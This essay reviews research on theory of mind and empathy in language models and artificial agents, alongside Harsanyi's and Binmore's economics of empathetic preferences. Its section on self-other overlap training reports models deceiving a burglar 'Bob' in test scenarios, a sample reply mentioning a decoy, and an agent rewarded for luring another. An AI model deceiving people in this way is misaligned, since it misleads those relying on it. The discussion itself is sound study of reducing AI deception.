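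Knowing what someone believes is also different from using it to predict what he will do. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tested models on both. Llama 3.1 8B identified the character's state of mind 99.4 per cent of the time but predicted the resulting behaviour correctly only 28.9 per cent of the time, when guessing between the two possible answers would have scored about 50 per cent. This is like agreeing that the patient thinks the surgeon is drunk, then predicting that he will calmly let the surgeon operate. Perhaps the model was predicting what someone who knew the truth would do.

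Reminding the model of the character's state of mind raised its score on behaviour to 63.2 per cent. Much of the failure therefore came from not using an answer it could already give. SimToM was the best prompting method in only one of the twelve combinations of three models and four question sets, where it raised the score from 40.5 to 45.6 per cent. All three models were small, so these results may not hold for the strongest ones.

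None of these tests measures whether a model feels anything. In *Heartificial Intelligence*, Williams and Rosman (2025) gave language models standardised psychological tests and found that they were good at working out what others think and feel, but scored well below people on sharing those feelings. The first result is informative because answers about what others think and feel can be right or wrong. The second is harder to interpret because a model that describes itself as unmoved, or as deeply moved, may only be giving the kind of answer its training encouraged.

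### Making "you" and "Bob" look alike

Self-other overlap training is meant to make models less deceptive, not to improve their predictions. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) took the idea from neuroscience studies in which people who make extreme sacrifices for others showed more similar brain responses to their own distress and another person's, and people with psychopathic traits showed less similar responses to their own pain and another person's.

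Researchers gave a language model pairs of prompts that differed only in who they were about. In one prompt, "you" plan to steal an object and have to suggest a room to yourself, while in the other, Bob plans to steal it and you have to suggest a room to him. The researchers measured the activity at one layer of the network for each prompt and trained the model to reduce the average squared difference between the two.

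To test the result, the researchers told each model that it was in a house with Bob, a burglar, and that both wanted to steal the same expensive object. Bob asked which room it was in, and the researchers counted it as deception if the model sent him to the room with the cheap object. They trained each model five times and tested each version on 250 examples. In a separate test, the model and Bob had seen an object in different places, and the model had to say where Bob thought it was.

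| Model | Deceptive answers before training | When told to be honest | After training | Correct about Bob's belief after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% | 100% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% | 95.2% |

The drop in deception is large, and for the two bigger models it carried over to a story about a treasure hunt, where deceptive answers disappeared. Mistral still deceived its rival there more than 99 per cent of the time. It is less certain that greater overlap caused the drop. In Gemma, the average difference between "self" and "other" activity didn't fall in the first set of layers the researchers checked, so they looked at another set, where it did.

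Even if overlap is the cause, it needn't involve concern for Bob. A model choosing a room for itself would name the one with the expensive object. If a question about Bob produces nearly the same activity, the model will name that room to him as well. In one sample answer that Carauleanu and colleagues give from after the training, the model directs Bob to the right room but adds that "The plastic fork in the bedroom is a decoy to mislead others," which someone who had decided to be honest with Bob wouldn't say.

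A second experiment raises the same doubt. A red agent that didn't know which of two landmarks was the goal followed a blue agent that did, and the blue agent earned rewards for luring it to the wrong one. Here "self" meant the blue agent's network activity with the red agent out of sight, and "other" meant its activity in the same scene with the red agent added. Making the two alike teaches the blue agent to respond as if nobody were following it. After training, it behaved much like an agent that had never had a reason to deceive, but an agent that ignores its follower can't deliberately help it either.

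### Can there be empathy without a difference?

On de Vignemont and Singer's definition, an observer who empathizes knows that the other person is the source of the feeling. A program that could not distinguish itself from Bob would not meet this condition, however similar its internal states became to his. *Empathy and Intersubjectivity* (May, 2017) describes much the same debate among philosophers about people. Some think that blurring self and other makes a radical altruism possible, while others think it rules out genuine altruism because there is no longer anyone else to be altruistic towards.

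Carauleanu and colleagues reply that they want to keep the distinctions a model needs for its tasks. They adjusted a single layer, used prompts about one kind of situation, and in the two-agent experiment added a penalty for moving differently from before. The test of Bob's beliefs supports them. The models could nearly always identify where Bob thought the object was, so the training didn't erase the difference between self and other, at least for beliefs about where things are. The largest model's accuracy fell slightly, which suggests that stronger training might erase that difference.

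Aims are likely to be a bigger problem than beliefs. Someone who asks a robot for coffee wants it to bring him one, not to make one for itself. To help him, the robot has to treat his wish as important and still represent it as his. Carauleanu and colleagues suggest that future work might increase the overlap between a system's preferences and its user's, but acknowledge that this would need careful balancing. Kuhn and colleagues add that the method depends on first finding the right representations of self and other inside the network, and consider it driven mainly by intuition.

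Further learning might also undo the overlap. Suppose an agent expects a reward of 10 when it is about to eat a biscuit and, because of the overlap, a reward of 2 when Joe is about to eat one. Joe eats the biscuit and the agent receives nothing. Because the prediction was wrong, an ordinary learning rule lowers it, perhaps to 1, then to a half, until Joe's biscuits no longer matter to the agent. In the experiment with the red and blue agents, the blue agent first learned to deceive, then received the overlap training while deception still earned rewards. The researchers don't report a later stage in which the overlap training stopped and the rewards continued, so the experiment doesn't show whether the blue agent would have stayed honest.

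## Another person's standpoint in a utility function

Self-other overlap training changes how a program represents another agent, in the hope that it will treat that agent better. Economists usually focus instead on what an agent wants, which they describe with a utility function. The function gives every outcome a number, and economists assume that the person picks the option with the highest number, or the highest average when chance plays a part. Binmore (2007) points out in *The Origins of Fair Play* that this requires no assumption about people's motives except that they pursue their goals consistently. A utility function can therefore describe a saint as easily as a miser, and another person can enter it in two different ways.

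### Caring about the patient and comparing lives with him

In a sympathetic preference, another person's welfare is part of one's own utility. Suppose the visitor can either pay for a better surgeon for the patient or buy himself a winter coat. The surgeon would add 10 to the patient's welfare, and the coat would add 4 to the visitor's comfort. If the visitor's utility is his own comfort plus half of the patient's welfare, the surgeon adds 5 to his utility and the coat adds 4, so he chooses the surgeon. Economists call this a "caring externality", as *Egalitarianism and altruism in health* explains. The weight on the other person's welfare can also be negative, as in envy.

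An empathetic preference is a preference between being one person in one situation and being someone else in a different situation. The visitor, for example, would probably rather be himself without a coat than the patient with the best surgeon in the city. This preference ranks two lives, but it doesn't commit him to helping anyone. An expert torturer could compare his own life with his victim's in the same way and still continue the torture.

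Despite their names, neither of these is sympathy in Hume's sense, because neither involves a feeling passing from one person to another. A sympathetic preference is closer to empathic concern but is a broader category, because a utility function may assign the same number to a visitor who helps for the patient's sake and to one who only wants the screams to stop.

### Who would enjoy the concert most?

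The economist John Harsanyi used empathetic preferences to compare the welfare of different people. *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008) begins with a ticket to a Mozart concert that he can't use and wants to give to a friend. He will choose the friend partly by judging who would enjoy it most. People make such judgements all the time, but many economists and philosophers have called them meaningless because nobody can look into another person's mind.

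Part of the difficulty is that different people's utilities have no common unit. A friend's choices between gambles can show how her own gains compare in size. If she would rather toss a coin between the concert and an evening at home than be sure of seeing a film, the step from the film to the concert is bigger for her than the step from home to the film. But her choices don't fix the unit, because she would choose exactly as before if we multiplied all her utilities by ten, just as a day gets no warmer when we measure it in Fahrenheit. So if the concert scores 8 for one friend and 6 for another, we still don't know who would enjoy it more.

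Harsanyi also distinguishes comparing how well off people are from comparing how much they would gain. Utilitarians want the largest total of welfare, so they need to compare only gains. The philosopher John Rawls, in the version of his theory that uses utility, gives priority to the worst-off person, so he needs to compare how well off people are.

Harsanyi's solution is an "extended" utility function, V(A, R), where A is a person's resources and circumstances, and R is the psychological characteristics that make people react differently. This is the same idea as writing a person's feelings as f(situation, person). To judge how the patient is faring, the visitor should put the patient's characteristics into the function instead of his own, which is a form of imagine-other perspective-taking. Harsanyi argued that V must be the same for everyone, because R already contains everything that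 makes people's utilities differ.

Nobody knows the form of V. Harsanyi expected people to make significant mistakes in estimating it, especially for those from very different cultures, but he thought a mistaken judgement could still be meaningful. He was less confident about judging people who claim to get great pleasure from some esoteric kind of abstract art. If the art didn't move him however hard he tried to appreciate it, he might never find out whether they were deceiving themselves.

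Harsanyi turned these comparisons into a moral judgement by asking what someone would choose if he had an equal chance of being anyone affected. That person would choose the option with the highest average utility, which also has the highest total utility if the number of people is fixed. Rawls later made a similar device famous as the "original position", in which people choose the rules of their society behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides who they are.

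### A night nurse or a stove

Much depends on the scale used to measure each person's gain. Suppose a hospital can afford either a night nurse or a stove for a room that two patients, Adam and Eve, share. Each patient's gain, compared with having neither the nurse nor the stove, is measured on that patient's own scale.

| | Adam's gain | Eve's gain | Total, if their units are equal | Smaller gain, if their units are equal | Total, if Eve's unit counts double | Smaller gain, if Eve's unit counts double |
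|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night nurse | 6 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| Stove | 3 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 11 | 3 |

If the units are equal, a utilitarian pays for the nurse, because 8 is more than 7. If one of Eve's units is worth two of Adam's, the utilitarian pays for the stove. The patients are the same in both cases, and each would make the same choices.

Someone who wants the smaller gain to be as large as possible changes his mind in the opposite direction. He pays for the stove if the units are equal. If Eve's units count double, he pays for the nurse, because he now thinks Eve gets plenty from either. Binmore (2006) describes the same reversal in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*. He divides each person's gain by a number he calls a social index, so counting Eve's units double means giving her half Adam's index. A low index helps a person under the utilitarian rule and hurts him under the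 egalitarian one.

Empathetic preferences are meant to supply the missing scale. An observer could ask himself which of two coin tosses he would prefer. In the first, he becomes either Adam with the nurse or Eve with neither improvement. In the second, he becomes either Adam with neither or Eve with the stove. If he prefers the second, Eve's gain of 4 is worth more to him than Adam's gain of 6, so he must count each of her units as more than one and a half of Adam's. Both verdicts in the table change when the rate is exactly one and a half. Harsanyi showed in 1977 that, under mild conditions, a single rate of this kind can describe all of a person's empathetic preferences between Adam and Eve.

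### Fairness and shared food

Ken Binmore, an economist and game theorist, thinks that people use something like the original position every day without noticing. They use it for small matters, such as who goes through a door first, who washes the dishes, and how much each guest takes of a popular dish. Many arrangements would work, just as driving on the left and driving on the right both do, so people need a way to choose one. Binmore believes that fairness evolved to do this.

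His account starts with food sharing. A vampire bat that fails to feed for about sixty hours is likely to die, and bats share blood with companions that have shared with them before. Early human foragers could have insured each other in much the same way. Neither of two foragers knew which of them would come home without food, so each had a reason to agree to terms he would find acceptable whether he was lucky or unlucky.

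At this stage each forager only has to imagine his own unlucky future self. To use the original position, he must imagine being someone else, and Binmore thinks family life prepared people for this. Evolution should give animals sympathetic preferences, so that they care about relatives in proportion to how closely they are related. Adam, for example, would count a full cousin's fitness as worth an eighth of his own. Binmore suggests that people came to treat strangers as honorary relatives, learned how much weight to give them by imitating others, and then used these weights to compare being one person with being another.

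The agreement they would reach depends on who enforces it. If an outside authority does, Binmore thinks the original position leads to the utilitarian rule. Without one, whoever lost the imaginary toss would ask for another toss, so the only stable agreements are those nobody wants to reopen, and these are egalitarian. He thinks early foragers had no outside authority.

The economist Robert Sugden, whose comments appear with Binmore's lecture, doubts that anyone reasons like this. At a crossroads, drivers let the first to arrive go first because they expect other drivers to do the same. They don't imagine a bargain or compare one another's utilities, yet they regard anyone who pushes in as unfair. Binmore replied that he too thinks norms evolve gradually, but that Harsanyi and Rawls had found something real about how fairness in particular works. Sugden seems right about the crossroads, but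 sharing a dish fairly with a guest who dislikes cheese requires some attention to the guest's point of view, though perhaps not a whole imaginary bargain.

Seabright (2006), in *The evolution of fairness norms*, raises a different problem for Binmore. Because Binmore assumes that people's preferences are purely self-regarding, he has to claim that foragers watched each other closely enough to stop anyone cheating. But if they did, Seabright argues, a sense of justice would have given them no further advantage, so it is hard to see why it evolved.

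### When impartial people disagree

Suppose Adam counts Eve's units as equal to his own, while Eve counts her own double. Both ignore which patient they are and add up the gains honestly, but Adam concludes that the hospital should pay for the nurse, and Eve concludes that it should pay for the stove. Each favours the option they would have chosen selfishly, so partiality may have influenced how they scaled the units.

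More knowledge might reduce such disagreements. According to *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (Harsanyi, 1955), the amount of factual information available about different people determines whether the weights on them have an objective basis or depend on value judgements. But two observers might know everything about a cheerful drunkard and an anxious scholar and still disagree about which they would rather be. V may explain why each man has his preferences, but it isn't obvious that an observer could also use it to decide which man's life to prefer.

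Harsanyi also replied by making the veil thicker, so that people behind it forget their empathetic preferences as well as their names and have to form new ones. He assumed that rational people in identical situations respond identically, so they would all form the same preferences. Binmore criticizes this in a chapter of *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*, edited by Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark. He says that asking people to make comparisons without their culture is like asking someone to pole-vault without a pole. He also asks how ordinary people could work out what the perfectly rational people behind the veil would prefer, and why they should adopt those preferences in place of their own.

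Binmore prefers to let people keep the empathetic preferences they grew up with. He expects members of one culture to end up with much the same ones, because people imitate those who do well. The process stops at what he calls an empathy equilibrium, where nobody could gain from pretending to have different empathetic preferences, as judged by their real ones.

This explanation of agreement has a serious drawback. Binmore shows that, at such an equilibrium, Adam and Eve each get exactly what they would have got by bargaining face to face with whatever power they had. He writes that social evolution tends "to leach out all moral content" from the original position. He thinks that fairness still matters in the short run, when people face a new problem before their standards have adjusted. But if Adam's stronger position has shaped the weights that everyone uses, Eve can't appeal to those weights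 to show that he has too much.

Another response is to accept that observers differ. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* proposes a plurality of observers. It also replaces Harsanyi's empathetic identification with sympathy, meaning care and concern, because the other person may have characteristics that an observer couldn't acquire without ceasing to be who he is. Goldie made a similar objection to imagining being someone else. An observer who cares about the other person can at least ask what would be good for that person without having to become them.

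It is less clear that this produces a common scale. Gandjour argues that recent models of this kind, like Harsanyi's, still don't let anyone compare the strength of different people's preferences. In *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Greaves and Lederman (2018) think that preferences about being other people make more sense than critics suppose, but don't find such preferences a promising basis for comparing welfare.

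### What the economists took from Hume and Smith

Harsanyi's article on comparing utilities mentions neither Hume nor Adam Smith, but Binmore calls Hume his "philosophical hero". *Binmore's Humeanism* (2006) notes that Binmore's book *Natural Justice* quotes Hume more than any other author. It also criticises both Binmore and Hume for a tendency to draw sweeping conclusions about human nature from limited historical evidence.

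In his lecture, Binmore admires Hume for his account of how people come to cooperate, not for his theory of sympathy. He quotes the *Treatise*: "I learn to do service to another, without bearing him any real kindness". People help because they expect the other person to return the favour, and they foresee what will happen if they refuse. Game theorists rediscovered this in the 1950s, when they proved that selfish people can sustain a very wide range of cooperative arrangements if they are patient, can observe one another, and expect to go on dealing together. Hume's helper has no sympathetic preference and does not need an empathetic one.

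Other parts of Hume and Smith fit the two kinds of preference better. Hume's benevolence, the desire for another person's happiness, is a sympathetic preference. Smith's claim to "change persons and characters" with a grieving father is closer to an empathetic preference, although Smith wanted to know what the father felt and didn't ask whether he would rather be the father. Binmore's lecture doesn't discuss Smith.

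### Five times λ

Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, built artificial agents that give weight to each other's results. They used active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent chooses actions that minimize a quantity called expected free energy. In these simulations, it is mostly just an expected cost, the payoff with its sign reversed. The agent minimizes

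`(1 − λ) × its own expected cost + λ × the other's expected cost`

where λ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the agent is selfish, and at 1 it considers only the other agent.

The agents played repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or defects without knowing what the other will do. If both cooperate, they get 3 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A selfish player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

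Let *p* be the chance that the other player cooperates. The expected payoffs are then:

| | If the agent cooperates | If the agent defects | Gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 3p | 5p + (1 − p) = 4p + 1 | −(p + 1) |
| The other player | 3p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 2p | 1 − p | 4 − p |

Weighting the two gains gives

`(1 − λ) × −(p + 1) + λ × (4 − p) = 5λ − p − 1`

so cooperating is the better choice when 5λ is greater than p + 1. If the other player is certain to defect, λ must be above 0.2, and if the other is certain to cooperate, λ must be above 0.4.

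Cooperation is harder to justify when the partner cooperates, because defecting against a cooperator earns the agent 2 more, while defecting against a defector earns it only 1 more. Cooperating also raises a defector's payoff by more (from 1 to 5) than a cooperator's (from 0 to 3). An agent with a λ of 0.3 would therefore cooperate with a partner it expected to defect and defect against one it expected to cooperate, which is the reverse of what most people would call fair.

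### What the agents did

The agents choose with some randomness, and most of all when the two options are nearly equal, so cooperation rises steeply with λ instead of appearing all at once. When both agents had the same λ and played 100 rounds, Albarracin and colleagues found these rates of mutual cooperation, averaged over 20 runs:

| λ of both agents | Agents that learn about each other | Agents that don't |
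|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 19.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.40 | 53.0% | 28.5% |
| 0.50 | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| 0.70 | 99.1% | 99.7% |

Learning here means estimating the other agent's habits from its moves, including how much weight it gives to its partner. It makes a large difference when λ is 0.30 or 0.40 and almost none above that. The formula suggests that this is because a forecast of *p* can change the better choice only when λ is between 0.2 and 0.4. It also suggests, oddly, that the agents may have cooperated more at 0.30 because they had learned that their partners often defected.

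Two other sets of simulations fit this reading. In both, an agent with a λ of 0.2 that did not learn faced a partner with a λ of 0.7, which nearly always cooperates. The two agents both cooperated in about 49 per cent of rounds in one set and 1.8 per cent in the other. With the amount of randomness the researchers generally used, the formula gives a 50 per cent chance of cooperating for an agent that expects defection and a 1.8 per cent chance for one that expects cooperation. The two sets probably differed in what the agents assumed about their partners.

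To separate prediction from concern, Albarracin and colleagues compared three kinds of agent. The first had no concern for its partner (a λ of 0) and didn't learn about it. The second also had a λ of 0 but did learn about its partner, which improved its predictions. The third learned in the same way but had a λ of 0.6. Two agents of the first kind never cooperated with each other, nor did two of the second, but two of the third cooperated in 95 per cent of rounds.

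The result for the selfish agents follows from the arithmetic. The agents in this comparison looked only one round ahead, and when λ is 0 the gain from cooperating is −(p + 1), which is negative whatever the forecast. The simulation therefore confirms that the program works as designed, but it is little evidence of whether prediction could ever lead selfish agents to cooperate.

When an agent with a λ of 0.3 faced a partner playing tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, planning two rounds ahead instead of one raised the agent's cooperation from 47 to 95 per cent. A completely selfish agent could also choose to cooperate. If tit-for-tat is about to cooperate, cooperating now and defecting next time earns 3 + 5 = 8, while defecting both times earns 5 + 1 = 6. The same calculation applies in the next round, so the agent keeps putting off its defection. Such an agent does its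 partner what Hume called a service, without feeling any kindness. Albarracin and colleagues accept that patient self-interest may explain some of the cooperation they attribute to λ.

Foresight doesn't help with every partner, however. When both agents had a λ of 0.3 and one of them planned three rounds ahead, mutual cooperation fell from 19.5 to 14.1 per cent. These agents responded only weakly to each other's last moves, so cooperating now did little to win cooperation later.

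### An agent that knows it is losing

When an agent with a λ of 0.6 met one with a λ of 0, the first cooperated and the second defected in every round. The selfish agent earned 5 per round and the other earned nothing. The formula predicts this, because 5 × 0.6 is 3, and p + 1 is never more than 2. The case for cooperating is strongest when the partner is certain to defect.

In a separate test against a player that always defected, the agent's forecasts were almost perfect, with a Brier score of 0.001 (the average squared error of a forecast, so 0 is perfect). It kept cooperating anyway. Cooperating was the better choice by its own standard, because it gave a weighted payoff of 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 5 = 3, and defecting would have given only 1.

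The model separates prediction from concern. Prediction supplies *p*, and λ determines how much the other player's results count. An agent can therefore forecast very well without any concern for the other player, and strong concern can stay the same whatever the forecast.

Albarracin and colleagues also tried agents that counted the other player's losses as gains, which is close to what Hume called malice. When two of these agents played each other, both defected in every round. Two selfish agents both defected in 99.9 per cent of rounds. In this game, whatever helps a selfish player also hurts the other, so an observer could hardly tell malice from indifference by behaviour alone.

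### Empathy in name

Albarracin and colleagues call λ the "empathy parameter" but explain that it stands only for empathic concern. It expresses a sympathetic preference, because the other player's payoff becomes part of the agent's own goal, without the agent considering whether it would rather be the other player.

The formula resembles Harsanyi's. An observer who had a chance λ of turning out to be the other player would weight the two payoffs in the same way, and when λ is 0.5 he would be Harsanyi's impartial observer. But Harsanyi's observer uses the weights only to judge which outcome is better, and then returns to his own preferences. Binmore points out that two people who agreed behind the veil to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma would each have a reason to defect when they came to play. An agent with a high λ has no such reason, because it acts on the weights.

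The model also assumes the common scale that Harsanyi was looking for. Doubling all of the other player's payoffs wouldn't affect that player's preferences, but cooperation would then be the better choice when λ was greater than (p + 1) ÷ (9 − p), and the range from 0.2 to 0.4 would fall to about 0.11 to 0.25. A λ of 0.3 therefore has no definite meaning until someone decides how the two players' units compare. The simulations don't require that decision because both players' payoffs come from the same table.

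The model involves less perspective-taking than the paper's title suggests. The agent models the other player with the same structure it uses to model itself, an idea the researchers took from simulation theory. But separate parts of the program predict the other player's moves, and unlike some programs that model others on themselves, the agent doesn't run its own decision-making in the other's place. It also doesn't have to discover what the other player wants.

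The program doesn't represent shared feeling either, as Albarracin and colleagues acknowledge. They set λ by hand and keep it fixed throughout each interaction, so their simulations show what a given amount of concern does in this game, but not where concern comes from. In Hume's account, by contrast, the visitor's goodwill grows out of a fear he has caught from the patient.

Albarracin and colleagues suggest letting λ fall when a partner takes advantage of the agent and rise when the partner cooperates. This would protect the agent from being exploited indefinitely. But if the agent's concern depended entirely on what it got in return, it would be hard to say that it cared about the partner for the partner's own sake.
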